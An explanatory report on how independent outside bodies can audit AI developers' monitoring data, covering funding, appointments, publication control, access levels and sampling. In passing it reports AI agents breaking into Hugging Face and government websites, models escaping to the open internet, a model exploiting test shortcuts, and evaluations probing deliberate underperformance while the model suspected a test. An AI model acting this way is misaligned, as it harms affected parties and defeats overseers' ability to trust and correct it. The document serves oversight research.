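# Independence of oversight bodies with access to AI monitoring data

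## What is AI monitoring data, and who outside the developer can check it?

AI monitoring data is the record that an AI developer keeps of what its models and their users do: conversations, step-by-step logs of models at work, alerts from automated monitors, and human reviewers' decisions on those alerts. The developers discussed most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Outsiders have seen little of their monitoring data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop wrote in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that governments and the public had very little information about how people use AI systems and with what effects. That has begun to change. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, both companies widened their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which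 AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. In September 2026, they and four other firms signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

An oversight body is any organisation outside the developer that checks the developer's monitoring data or decides who else may see it. Some of these bodies have legal powers, while others are invited by the developer and can examine only what it allows.

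### What the records contain

The most familiar records are users' conversations with a model, which the company running the model stores. Classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as threats or weapons, scan these conversations and raise an alert when something matches. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against misuse lists several layers, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, and threat intelligence.

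An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It leaves a different kind of record, a transcript of its tool calls and their results. The transcript often also includes the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before it acts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that access to these traces helps an evaluator tell whether a model cannot do something or is only declining to, and that it can expose dangerous patterns of reasoning.

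There is an enormous amount of this material. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet, in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 working years. Even with its own models and tools for inspecting their internals, Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January.

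Developers also keep records of their own staff's use of models. These records matter because the newest models are used only inside the company for their first weeks or months. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, outsiders have almost no evidence of their own. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code (its coding agent), monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to code), security monitoring, and informal monitoring through staff's daily use of the model.

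Training runs also produce records: checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, behaviours that monitors flagged, and any interventions that followed. OpenAI has agreed to give one outside assessor access to the records of flagged behaviours and interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Monitoring data also includes the access log, which records who looked at the other records, when, and for what stated reason. Charnock and colleagues discuss such audit trails as protection for the developer against a careless or dishonest evaluator. The log can also protect users, because it shows which of the developer's own staff and contractors have been reading their conversations.

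A record can also be missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the gap to a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off blocking and logging together, so reviewers received no alerts. An outsider who asked for every such alert from those platforms would have received an empty file, which the developer could have provided in good faith. Someone would have had to check the raw transcripts to find anything.

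Who holds the records depends on who runs the model. Stein and colleagues note that OpenAI both develops and hosts its models, while Microsoft hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral. Anyone with the hardware can privately run an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters the developer has published. When they do, there is no central store of records for an oversight body to inspect.

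### The path of one alert

The public learned how an alert travels through OpenAI because of a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, and the letter and the press reports together give the sequence:

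1. The user described scenarios involving gun violence in conversations with ChatGPT, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic.
2. An automated system that scans for misuse detected the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms the timing.
3. The case went to human review. CP24 (2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of this stage: a small team trained on the company's usage policies reads the conversations, may ban the account, and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm.
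4. The reviewers had two questions to settle. They found that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI banned the account. They also considered a referral to the police and decided against it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".
5. OpenAI kept some record of all this. It could hardly have told the minister in February what its staff had concluded in June otherwise.

An outside reader of that record could ask whether the reviewers had applied the threshold correctly and, separately, whether the threshold was any good. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account under the new protocol. The record would not have shown that Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. An oversight body that reads only alerts does not learn what the monitor missed.

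Anthropic's process led to the opposite decision in Florida, where a woman had used Claude as a diary. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that Claude's safety systems flagged an entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it, and sheriff's deputies detained her. She is charged with making a written threat of violence. Reviews of such decisions therefore have to look for mistaken referrals as well as missed ones.

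### Why outsiders want the records, and why developers guard them

People without access to monitoring data depend on what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would begin regularly publishing reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). These reports are welcome, but readers cannot tell whether they cover every incident or only a fraction. OpenAI also made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without the total number of serious alerts, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI refers most of them to police or very few.

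Records can also show whose AI agents took an action. The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian and an American government website, and it recognised methods it had earlier attributed to OpenAI's agents. It could not attribute the new attempts to OpenAI with enough confidence, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI's own transcripts might have shown whether its agents were responsible.

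Developers have real, if convenient, reasons for caution, and the clearest is privacy. People type things into a chatbot that they would not show a stranger, and each additional reader intrudes further on their privacy, whether that reader works for the developer or for a watchdog. Stein and colleagues see two ways around this problem. Users can consent to donate their data, or analysts can work with anonymised material. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) already takes the second approach, with a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Such a study can show what people do with the tool, but to judge whether a reviewer was right about a particular account, somebody has to read the conversation.

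Outside access also raises concerns about trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that one who learns where the misuse classifiers are weak holds information an attacker would want. They think leaks are unlikely and the risk is manageable with temporary accounts, access limited to what each evaluator's role requires, and document rooms on the developer's premises. Other industries routinely use such measures. If they are right, sensitivity is a poor reason to refuse access outright rather than control it.

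### Who the outside bodies are

Seven kinds of body can get at some of these records, by quite different routes.

- Contracted evaluators test a model or review a document under an agreement with the developer, usually in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, NPR reports. Money need not change hands. The nonprofit METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, and for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* Anthropic gave it a nonpublic document with some results of internal monitoring.
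- Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* a six-week stay.
- Government institutes supply technical expertise to ministers and agencies. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model, according to CKOM. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is to test models before release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objects that early reports of the plan left out monitoring after release, which the centre itself had called "a crucial practice".
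- Independent verification organisations are private assessors that would work under standards or a licence set by government. The nonprofit Fathom has pushed legislation to create them.
- Regulators can demand information by law. The European Union's AI Act, as Stein and colleagues summarise it, requires certain reporting once a system is on the market, including documentation of serious incidents.
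- Courts come in when somebody sues. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports, and British Columbia and Florida have brought cases of their own. A judge can order a company to produce records, though only those that bear on the case, and often long after the event.
- Boards set up by companies stand half inside. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the company's risk report. It had not done so for the August 2026 edition, notes the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who would have used the power.

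### Two directions of request

Any of these bodies may publish figures on access, but the figures mean little unless the reader knows who made the requests and who decided them. An oversight body may approve or refuse requests from others, such as academics, police forces or the developer's own analysts, to see monitoring data. It may also make requests itself, which the developer grants or refuses. The approval rate is the share of decided requests that were granted, and it should come with a note on whether it includes requests granted only after changes.

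A high approval rate can be a warning or a good sign, depending on who grants the requests. Suppose a board receives 200 requests to read users' conversations and grants 199. The applicants may have been scrupulous, staff may have talked people into withdrawing weak requests, or nobody may have read the forms. Because the board exists to refuse bad requests, only one refusal is a warning, though well short of proof. If an evaluator asks a developer for 200 sets of transcripts and receives 199, the same 99.5 per cent is a good sign, because the developer is the party with something to hide and it refused almost nothing. It is a weaker sign if the evaluator asked only for what it expected to get.

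It can be hard to tell whether even a single request for access has been met. On 10 April 2026, Solomon said that Canada's institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). Later that month, he said the institute was still working with the company to obtain access (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). Protocols are the rules staff use to handle alerts, so an institute that has them can judge the rules, but it would also need the alerts and decisions to know whether anyone follows them.

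An oversight body is independent to the extent that the developer cannot control what the body examines, whom it assigns, what it concludes or what it publishes. It is effective if its check would probably find any serious problem that exists, and if somebody would then have to act on the finding. Rubber-stamping means approving something without a review that could have led to a refusal.

Independent oversight is not necessarily effective. Stein and colleagues credit civil society groups with uncovering many incidents and misuses of AI, but restricted access to industrial information limits how far such groups can audit a company. Transluce faced a similar limit in the case of the government websites. It was free to investigate and publish, but it could not say with confidence whose agents were involved.

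## What makes an oversight body independent of the developer?

Rules can make an oversight body formally independent, but its independence in practice depends especially on whether it keeps its access, income and staff after it displeases the developer.

Rules that look strict may not make auditors independent if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies every audit team every two years, no team may audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues,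 2013) reports that when engineers repeated the measurements, they found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

AI evaluators describe a similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan repeats what she hears from them: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and names no evaluators. Such caution doesn't show up in a contract, and outsiders can hardly detect it, because an evaluator that has never upset a developer may be timid or may have found nothing wrong. Outsiders can, however, examine the means a developer has of putting pressure on an evaluator.

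### Who appoints and removes the members

A developer that picks sympathetic members has little need to pressure them later. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known case of a company setting up its own overseer and then giving up some control over it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the Board in 2019 to rule on whether particular posts should stay up. A founding member of the Board writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first members and that the Board now recruits its own.

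Independence also depends on how easily a company can remove the body's members. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two other members of the Board, recommend staggered fixed terms, with removal only for cause, so that a company cannot remove a whole body after one unwelcome decision. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper the trust is powerful, because directors it appointed hold a majority on the company's board. But its trustees need reappointment after one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it.

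A developer can influence which individuals serve as embedded evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Any company would want to screen people who will see its source code, but a veto it doesn't have to explain can exclude a skilled investigator as easily as a security risk. If OpenAI had to give a security reason for each refusal, and the evaluator could publish the number of refusals, readers could begin to tell whether OpenAI was using the veto for security.

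### Who pays, and what else the developer buys

Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm, audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. An inquiry into only who paid for the audit, and how much, would have missed the consulting work, which also gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. This raises the question of whether Accenture has a similar reason to keep Anthropic happy.

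Bond-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and usually the borrower pays for the grade. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide some quantitative evidence of this problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged a class of complex debt securities more accurately than the business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. These comparisons are better evidence than the Andersen story because the thing being judged stays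 the same and only the judge's incentives change.

After the failures of auditors and credit rating agencies, American officials introduced reforms but still let the companies being checked hire their own checkers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee American auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to a client. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that out of the act. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that a client could no longer wait to see its rating before paying. The client could still choose a different agency next time. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors.

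### The Gujarat experiment

They tested one themselves, with the cooperation of Gujarat's regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. The other half came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which was enough to do the measurements and leave a modest profit. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than the work would have cost.
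3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors also put 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously low. The engineers found only 19 per cent there.

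Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from roughly 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Some cheating continued, as assigned auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band for particles, compared with 14 per cent on re-measurement.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in water, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants that hired their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest values, it dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

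Only the worst polluters cleaned up, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator even if an auditor reported them honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent.

### Which part of the package worked, and what carries over to AI

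Duflo and colleagues introduced the assignment, the central payment and the re-checks together because the sample was too small to test each one alone, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them, so the difference did not arise merely because the new rules attracted more honest firms. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the assigned plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The bonus appears to have caused the rise, though nobody randomised its timing. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently faced a re-check became more accurate at plants outside the scheme.

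The rest is reasoning, though fairly persuasive. Central payment alone would still let plants choose a lenient auditor. Re-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors work. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the measurements, and without re-checks an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing the work. If any part is indispensable, it is probably taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because central payment and re-checks would be much less effective without it. Gujarat's regulator seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

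The basic finding about incentives would probably hold for AI monitoring data, because the same audit firms reported differently depending on who had picked them, and nothing about that is specific to pollution. Random assignment is harder to copy. In the first year, 42 firms were auditing plants in the sample, and any of them could do the job. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and one that studies models' internals cannot replace one that tests for bioweapons knowledge. A neutral body could still choose among those qualified for a given task. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, as one surely would with an AI developer's internal systems.

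Re-checking is easier with AI in one respect. Emissions change from day to day, but a stored transcript stays the same, so a second reviewer can read exactly what the first one read. Scoring the result is harder, because Gujarat's emissions limits are numbers, while two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a conversation shows an imminent threat. A bonus for matching the second reviewer would partly reward guessing that reviewer's opinion.

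The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI oversight, because it depended on a regulator that could impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its power or water cut off at least once. The 2026 agreements between developers and evaluators are voluntary, and nobody who receives an honest report under them has comparable powers. Even in Gujarat, about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year despite the threat of penalties, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file.

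### Four ways to pay for oversight

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay an evaluator directly, as Anthropic does with Accenture. This is quick and needs no new institution, but it is also how Gujarat's plants paid for their audits before the reform. Duflo and colleagues accept that a famous firm's need to protect its reputation helps, especially where a few large firms dominate. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

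Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead. They suggest that each contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a share worth roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in mid-2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

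One objection to such a fund is that it would assess the same companies that pay into it. Although the companies compete, they may all prefer undemanding assessors, and if contributions are voluntary, they can all threaten to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie would even have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, convene the founding members and provide the initial money. Still, no single company could punish an assessor by cancelling its contract, and companies might welcome close examination of their competitors. Much depends on whether the fund keeps control of choosing the assessors. If each developer picks its own, it can still shop for a lenient one, even though the fund pays.

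An oversight body funded by governments doesn't depend on the developer for money, but it does depend on the state. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, make this point about a UN panel of 40 experts, which named its funders (three governments and a foundation) but gave no amounts or conditions. They argue that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence, though they say they have no evidence of capture. For comparison, they cite the UN's climate panel, where governments' line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers is a bigger problem than funding.

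Governments also have their own dealings with AI developers. According to Just Security, the American military has used Anthropic's model in operations, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over that use. It adds that some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. A government inspector might be pressured to be lenient with a supplier or harsh with a critic. When the records are people's private conversations, the public also has reason to ask what else the state might do with them.

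Some nonprofits avoid both sources of payment by raising their own money. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. A developer can't threaten to stop paying an evaluator that takes no fee, but it can still withhold access next time. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support assessment on the scale they think necessary. An evaluator with one large donor also becomes dependent on that donor.

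Of the four, a pooled fund that also selects the evaluator comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The Oversight Board is a halfway version, funded through a trust to which Meta is still the only contributor. Yoshino and Lemos argue that funding for such bodies should be irrevocable, so that a company cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes. That protects money already in the trust, but a body with a single donor still has to consider how its decisions could affect the next contribution.

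Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions requiring Meta to restore or remove posts. It has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part. One founding member has publicly criticised Meta's retreat from content moderation. All of this comes from members with an interest in the Board's reputation, and adoption "in part" could include minor changes. Still, it is some evidence that a company-funded body can contradict its funder and keep operating. The Board's binding power covers only individual posts, however. A body with the same power over AI monitoring data could reverse a decision on one user's account but could not require the developer to change the threshold that led to it.

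### Where the staff came from and where they go next

AI companies employ many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models, so people move in both directions between these companies and oversight bodies. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which develops standards for AI audits (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and then went to work on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

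None of these moves is evidence that anybody softened a finding, and someone who has worked inside a developer knows where to look. The risk is easier to judge when it involves money. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may hold shares they cannot sell for some time, so an assessor could lose money because of a damaging report. They also worry about assessors who hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Disclosing shareholdings would address part of this. A waiting period before an assessor could join the company would address more, but it would make recruiting in a small field even harder.

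Independence can also suffer from how the developer treats its own employees. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and their colleague Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them have left former colleagues afraid to work with outside organisations as they used to. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, an evaluator with excellent contractual terms could find that nobody inside the developer wants to talk to it.

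### Who sets the scope

Even an honest assessment can mislead if the question it answers is too narrow. In October 2026, METR published a proposal for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR the following month, with a footnote saying that the assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI also set different terms for each of its four assessors, and Transluce can consult only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

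A narrower scope may have innocent causes, such as a shortage of staff or time. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess whether its behaviour follows its intended goals. Such an evaluation is sound as long as nobody cites it as evidence that the model has no problems. An evaluator's independence depends on whether it can follow leads outside the agreed list and whether it may tell readers what it did not examine. If the evaluator has no freedom to follow leads, a developer that knows where its problems are can set the scope to exclude them. NPR describes the present balance of power as lopsided, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on.

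### Who controls publication

The two largest developers in these negotiations have promised evaluators editorial freedom but have reportedly sought to limit it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October.

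Both companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models operate. These new firms have the least freedom under this policy, and they also have the most to gain from a friendly first engagement. OpenAI said it does not seek the right to approve the full text, but normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

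A right to redact can become a veto if the developer alone decides what is confidential. At least one existing contract bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and readers sometimes need details that developers regard as trade secrets to judge a risk. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, reproduced in the thezvi newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, partly address this problem. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which lets the public know that some evidence is missing even if they can't see it.

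Another proposal would keep trade secrets from leaking by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But it would also tie each evaluator to a single client, which Koivula and Tlaie list as a threat to independence.

### What the evaluators ask for

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but also the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. Some of them therefore work for organisations that would do the embedding, and have an interest in good terms. They set five minimum conditions:

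1. **Independence.** No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or pays it in a way that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation across the main areas of risk, and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
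3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence after a redaction process with a time limit. Companies may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.
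5. **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own senior staff would have for comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The exception in the last condition is awkward for anyone who wants to check monitoring data, because users' conversations are sensitive customer data. Under a literal reading, an evaluator could study how OpenAI's monitors work but be denied access to the conversations that triggered them.

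Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition. The letter does allow the developer to pay the evaluator directly, provided that the amount does not depend on the findings. AI Evaluator Forum calls the list incomplete, and a notable omission, given the Gujarat example, is that the company still chooses its evaluator. Secure funding would help an organisation that loses a client over an honest report, but the client could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the next year.

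## How much must the body be able to see?

A body that sees only the records a developer selects can check how the developer handled those records, but it can't tell what the developer left out. Suppose OpenAI shows an evaluator 50 alerts, and the evaluator agrees with every decision the reviewers made. The evaluator still knows nothing about the other alerts, or about dangerous conversations that never triggered one. A selection can mislead even if nobody meant it to, because staff who search with keywords they already know will mostly find the parts of a problem they already understand.

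How much access a body needs depends on the claims it wants to make. A single transcript can prove that a reviewer made a mistake. To estimate how often reviewers make mistakes, the body needs a sample that the developer didn't choose. It can say that something never happened only if it can search all the records and has good reason to think none are missing.

### Access levels for testing models

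Researchers have worked out scales of access for testing models, and these are a useful starting point for monitoring data. Charnock and colleagues consider what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they get. They propose three levels:

- At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works.
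- At AL2, or grey-box access, they also see part of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it.
- At AL3, or white-box access, they can examine the model's parameters and internal activity, retrain it, and read comprehensive documentation.

Charnock and colleagues suggest access level AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the result. They relate these levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise evaluators "appropriate" access without concretely defining it. Too little time can limit evaluators as much as too little access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

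Evaluators who look beyond a model's final answers sometimes reach a different conclusion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two such cases. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the attempts and excluded those in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. Anyone who saw only the scores would have overestimated GPT-5.4's abilities and been too confident that GPT-5.5 would not deliberately underperform.

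### The access-risk matrix

Deeper access also gives an evaluator, or anyone who steals the evaluator's password, more to misuse. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to assess how much more. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

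Their matrix sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, a medium rating that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safety controls | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its authorisation |
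|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings rest partly on expert opinion because companies disclose few incidents. Two of their conclusions apply directly to monitoring data. First, every kind of access carries some risk, so a developer can't eliminate the risk by offering only minimal access. Second, stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make all the other risks worse, so developers and evaluators have to manage them whatever the evaluator is examining.

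The matrix has no row for monitoring data. The closest is evaluation data and results, which Hurel and colleagues rate high for accidental exposure. Monitoring data probably deserves at least the same rating, because a collection of alerts and missed alerts would show an attacker which kinds of misuse get through. A leak could also harm the people whose conversations are in the data, a risk the matrix omits. All eight of its risks concern the developer's model and what somebody might do with it.

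### Four levels of access to monitoring data

A comparable scale for monitoring data could have four levels of increasing access: summaries, transcripts the developer chooses, a random sample the body draws, and live search of the full store.

If a body sees only summaries, such as a monthly count of alerts and bans, it can check whether the figures are consistent and ask about sudden changes, but it has to trust the developer about all the underlying data. Selected transcripts let it judge individual decisions, and they are more useful if the body writes the selection rule. A request for "every alert about weapons that a reviewer closed within a minute in June" leaves the developer much less discretion than a request for "some representative alerts".

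To draw a random sample, the body first needs a numbered list of every record from the period. It picks numbers with its own random generator, and the developer hands over the matching records. The developer must commit to the list before it learns the picks, or it could drop awkward records from the list afterwards. If a share *p* of the records has a problem, a sample of *n* records will contain at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For about a 95 per cent chance of including one, the body needs a sample of about 3,000 records if one in 1,000 has the problem, and about 3 million if one in a million does.

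Random samples are good at finding common failures, such as reviewers who routinely ignore the company's own threshold, but often miss rare ones. An oversight body can learn more from a sample by drawing heavily from risky categories, such as serious alerts that led to no action. It should still include some conversations that raised no alert, because any problems the monitors missed will be among them.

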